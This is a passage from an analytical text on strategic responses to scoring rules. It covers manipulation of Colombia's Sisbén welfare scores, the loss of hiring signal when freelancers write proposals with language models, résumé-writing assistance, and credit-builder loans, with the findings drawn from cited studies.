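### What bunching can test

The shape of a distribution can help distinguish between models of response. In the invented example below, the number of families rises steadily with the score, and families that score 47 or less receive a benefit. The table compares three ways scores might fall.

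| Score | Families at the start | Best response, at most 3 points | Everyone drops 3 points | An official lowers 30% of scores above 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 or more |
| 46 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 60 or more |
| 47 | 70 | 340 | 100 | 70 or more |
| 48 | 80 | 0 | 110 | 56 |
| 49 | 90 | 0 | 120 | 63 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 130 | 70 |
| 51 | 110 | 110 | 140 | 77 |

If families respond optimally to a hard cutoff, their scores bunch at 47, with a gap above it. For a linear score, the gradient model instead predicts that everyone drops three points, which shifts the whole distribution and keeps it smooth. Both responses make the same 270 families eligible, so the number of beneficiaries cannot show which one happened. A curved score also produces a smooth shift under the gradient model, as long as the steps are short enough that no one overtakes someone who started ahead.

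The Colombian records look most like the last column. The drop at 47 shows that somebody was aiming at the cutoff, which a gradient response alone would not explain. But some families remained just above it, many of the suspicious files had scores between 35 and 47, and the 45,000 had 31. A family that had to give up possessions to lower its score would stop as soon as it qualified, but an official copying a set of answers could produce a score of 31 as easily as 46.

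However, the shape alone is not enough to identify who made the changes. The last column would look the same if 30% of families had learned the formula and lied. Camacho and Conover could attribute the changes to officials only because they also had the answers, the interview dates and the election results.

People may have adapted even when the distribution of scores is smooth. For example, the lack of bunching in real credit scores does not rule out a general rise in scores, which would not cause bunching. Detecting such a rise requires a second source, such as a survey of people with nothing to gain.

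Bunching also undermines a common way of measuring a benefit's effects. Researchers often compare people just on either side of a cutoff, assuming they are otherwise alike. That assumption fails once officials or applicants choose who falls on which side.

### Drift in later versions

Colombia began to replace the first version in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. The most important feature was now the housing stratum, an official rating of the area where a family lives. According to *El Sisbén: su diseño y evolución* (2010), a policy note from the Universidad de los Andes, this version withstood manipulation better, but there were signs that people were manipulating the stratum. Although the formula was secret, citizens asked for a lower stratum to reduce their scores, according to *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016),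 a document from the national council for economic and social policy (CONPES).

The third version, in use from 2011, dropped the stratum and let each programme set its own cutoff. By 2016 twenty national programmes had set cutoffs, which ranged from 23 to 62 in the largest cities. A family whose score falls from 60 to 50 gains nothing if the only cutoff is 47, but with many cutoffs, almost any fall within their range might qualify it for another programme. Families therefore have a reason to value a lower score for its own sake. This is closer to the situation the gradient model describes, and it should lead to a general downward shift in scores more than a large cluster below one cutoff.

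The distribution of scores shifted. CONPES reports that the number of people with scores below 30, low enough to qualify for almost every programme, grew by 13% a year up to 2015, while the whole register grew by 4.4%. The number with scores from 30 to 50 fell by 1.7% a year. Because these bands are wide, the figures could still hide clusters of scores at particular cutoffs.

Municipalities could calculate a preliminary score before the planning department issued the official one. According to CONPES, this let both local staff and citizens see which changes lowered the score. Changing an answer and checking the new score is a practical way to find the direction of the gradient.

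CONPES describes a family that had lived in a house and then reported living in a single room, with nothing else changed. Its score fell from 12 to 5.1. Another family reported less schooling and more members than before, and its score fell from 13.7 to 1.9. Both had started well below 23, the lowest cutoff listed for the largest cities, so if they lived in one of those cities, their scores already qualified them for every programme. A family that knew the cutoffs and cared only about qualifying would then have had no reason to lower its score further, so these families may have valued a lower score in itself or not known the cutoffs. But CONPES chose them as examples of suspicious records, so they may not be typical.

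Gaming was probably only part of the reason for the drift. From 2011 to 2015, the share of registered people with scores of 50 or less rose from 70% to 78%, while income poverty in the country fell from 34% to 28%. But the register still held information from 2009 to 2011 for 74% of the people on it. Families whose lives had improved avoided a new interview because they were afraid of losing benefits. Avoiding an update can also be a strategic response, but most models of strategic classification leave it out because they assume that the decision-maker sees everyone's current features.

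The formula was also becoming outdated, since its weights came from the 2005 census. The planning department applied it to a national household survey and found that it missed a growing share of people in income poverty, from about 20% in 2011 to 28.5% in 2015. That calculation did not use answers from the register, so false answers there cannot explain this decline in accuracy.

The clearest sign of false answers is the share of households recorded as living in one type of dwelling, which was no more than 7% in the survey but 24% to 43% in the register, depending on the area. The register covered roughly three-quarters of Colombians, so even the inclusion of every household of this type could not explain such a large difference.

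In March 2021, a fourth version replaced the 0–100 score with lettered groups, according to Bogotá's planning office, the Secretaría Distrital de Planeación. CONPES had also planned a single national database to stop municipalities from calculating scores in advance. Advice on how to get a lower classification was still appearing in 2026, when the newspaper El Cronista published some.

### Applications written with language models

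On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Employers read the proposals and choose, so there is no scoring formula that could leak. Workers used to have to read a job advert to tailor a proposal to it, but a language model can now do the tailoring in seconds. In the gradient model, this is like a sudden increase in the step size for tailoring alone. Tailoring counts as gaming if it improves the proposal without making the worker any better at the job.

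*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted on one platform between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model graded how well proposals fitted the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. The average score was 5.2 before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 7.5 from late March 2024. Proposals written with the AI tool that the platform introduced in April 2023 averaged 11.9.

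As proposals improved, they became less useful to employers for predicting how well a worker would do the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored three points higher went with a 5 percentage point higher chance that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. From late March 2024 the difference was zero, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Employers also came to value better proposals less. They had valued an improvement of one standard deviation about as much as a $26 cut in price, and this fell to $15.

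The improvement was uneven, like the adaptation in the Kenyan experiment, so employers could not correct for it by expecting more of everyone. The standard deviation grew from 3.0 to 4.6, probably because only some workers used a language model.

The time a worker spent on an application still predicted a good result almost as well as before. Employers cannot see this time, but Galdin and Silbert measured it from clicks. They had ratings only for hired workers, so they could not tell how the rejected ones would have done.

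Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform to examine who benefited. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the AI tool, which provided a comparison group. The researchers measured tailoring by the overlap in important words between a letter and the job advert, on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to the tool raised this by 0.021 on average. Weaker writers gained more, which narrowed the gap on this measure. The estimates imply a gain of 0.032 for a worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation less tailored than average, and 0.010 for one whose letters were one standard deviation more tailored.

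It is less clear whether better letters got people more work. Access to the tool raised the chance of an employer's reply by about 5%, but this result did not hold up in robustness checks. The correlation between tailoring and replies fell by 52% across the market. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote their own letters got less credit for tailoring them. The decline was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they noticed the change sooner.

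Employers moved weight to something harder to change, as the robust rule did in the Kenyan experiment. They relied more on workers' records on the platform, and the correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's later sample, 84% of applicants had never won a job on the platform.

These market-wide changes have no comparison group, because every employer on the platform faced the new letters. OpenAI had also released GPT-4, a more capable general-purpose model, a month before the platform's tool appeared. Language models may have changed the work as well as the applications, since they help people write code. To isolate the loss of information, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers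 hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This case is more extreme than the later data, in which employers still gave proposals some weight.

Experiments outside the platform support parts of this account. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, AI reduced evaluators' ability to distinguish skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4–9%, according to Columbia Business School's summary. In the two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

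### Help that makes ability easier to see

Some low-effort improvements to an application do not make it less informative. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, ran a randomised trial with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. Some of the new jobseekers got help with their résumés from software. It suggested corrections to spelling and grammar, as Blumberg explains in an article for MIT Sloan, but did not generate text. Employers hired the people who got help 8% more often and at 10% higher wages, and there was no evidence that these employers were less satisfied afterwards.

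Wiles and colleagues propose that clear writing in a résumé helps employers see ability that is already there. On this view, corrections raise a person's score by removing measurement error. If they had mainly helped weak workers pass as strong ones, employers should have been disappointed. Correcting a résumé is still gaming by the usual definition, because it does not make anyone better at the job.

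The results of the trial and the freelance studies can be reconciled. Galdin and Silbert found that, before ChatGPT, employers paid more for proposals tailored to the job but not clearly more for general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. Tailoring was informative because it took effort for each application, so it stopped being informative once ChatGPT removed that effort. Correct spelling may matter mainly because it makes a résumé easier to read, which it does even when software corrects the spelling.

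The trial shows how help affects the people who get it, but the effect could be different if everyone got it. If employers hire a fixed number of people, some of the 8% gain may have come at the expense of applicants without help. Wiles and Horton consult for the marketplace where they ran the trial.

When a credit-builder loan raises a borrower's credit score, the reason can be unclear. The lender keeps the borrowed money in a locked account, reports the borrower's monthly payments to credit bureaus, and releases the money once the loan is repaid. The borrower may have learned to pay on time, which is improvement. They may always have been reliable but had no record to prove it. Or the payments may have raised the score without giving lenders any information about how the borrower handles other debts.

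Scores would rise under all three explanations, but a lender could tell the explanations apart by offering the loans at random and comparing missed payments on other debts between people who did and didn't get the offer. If the loans improve people's habits, those who got the offer should miss fewer payments. If the loans only reveal who was already reliable, missed payments would stay the same but scores would predict them better. If the loans only raise scores, missed payments would stay the same and scores would predict them equally well or worse.

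Long-run gaps between groups are even harder to observe, because researchers must follow the same people through several rounds of decisions. The first Sisbén records do not allow this, since most households were interviewed only once. The freelance data cover at most three and a half years, and the differences described above are between stronger and weaker writers or workers, not between groups such as women and men. These data therefore cannot test the theorems about whether repeated adaptation widens or narrows gaps between groups.
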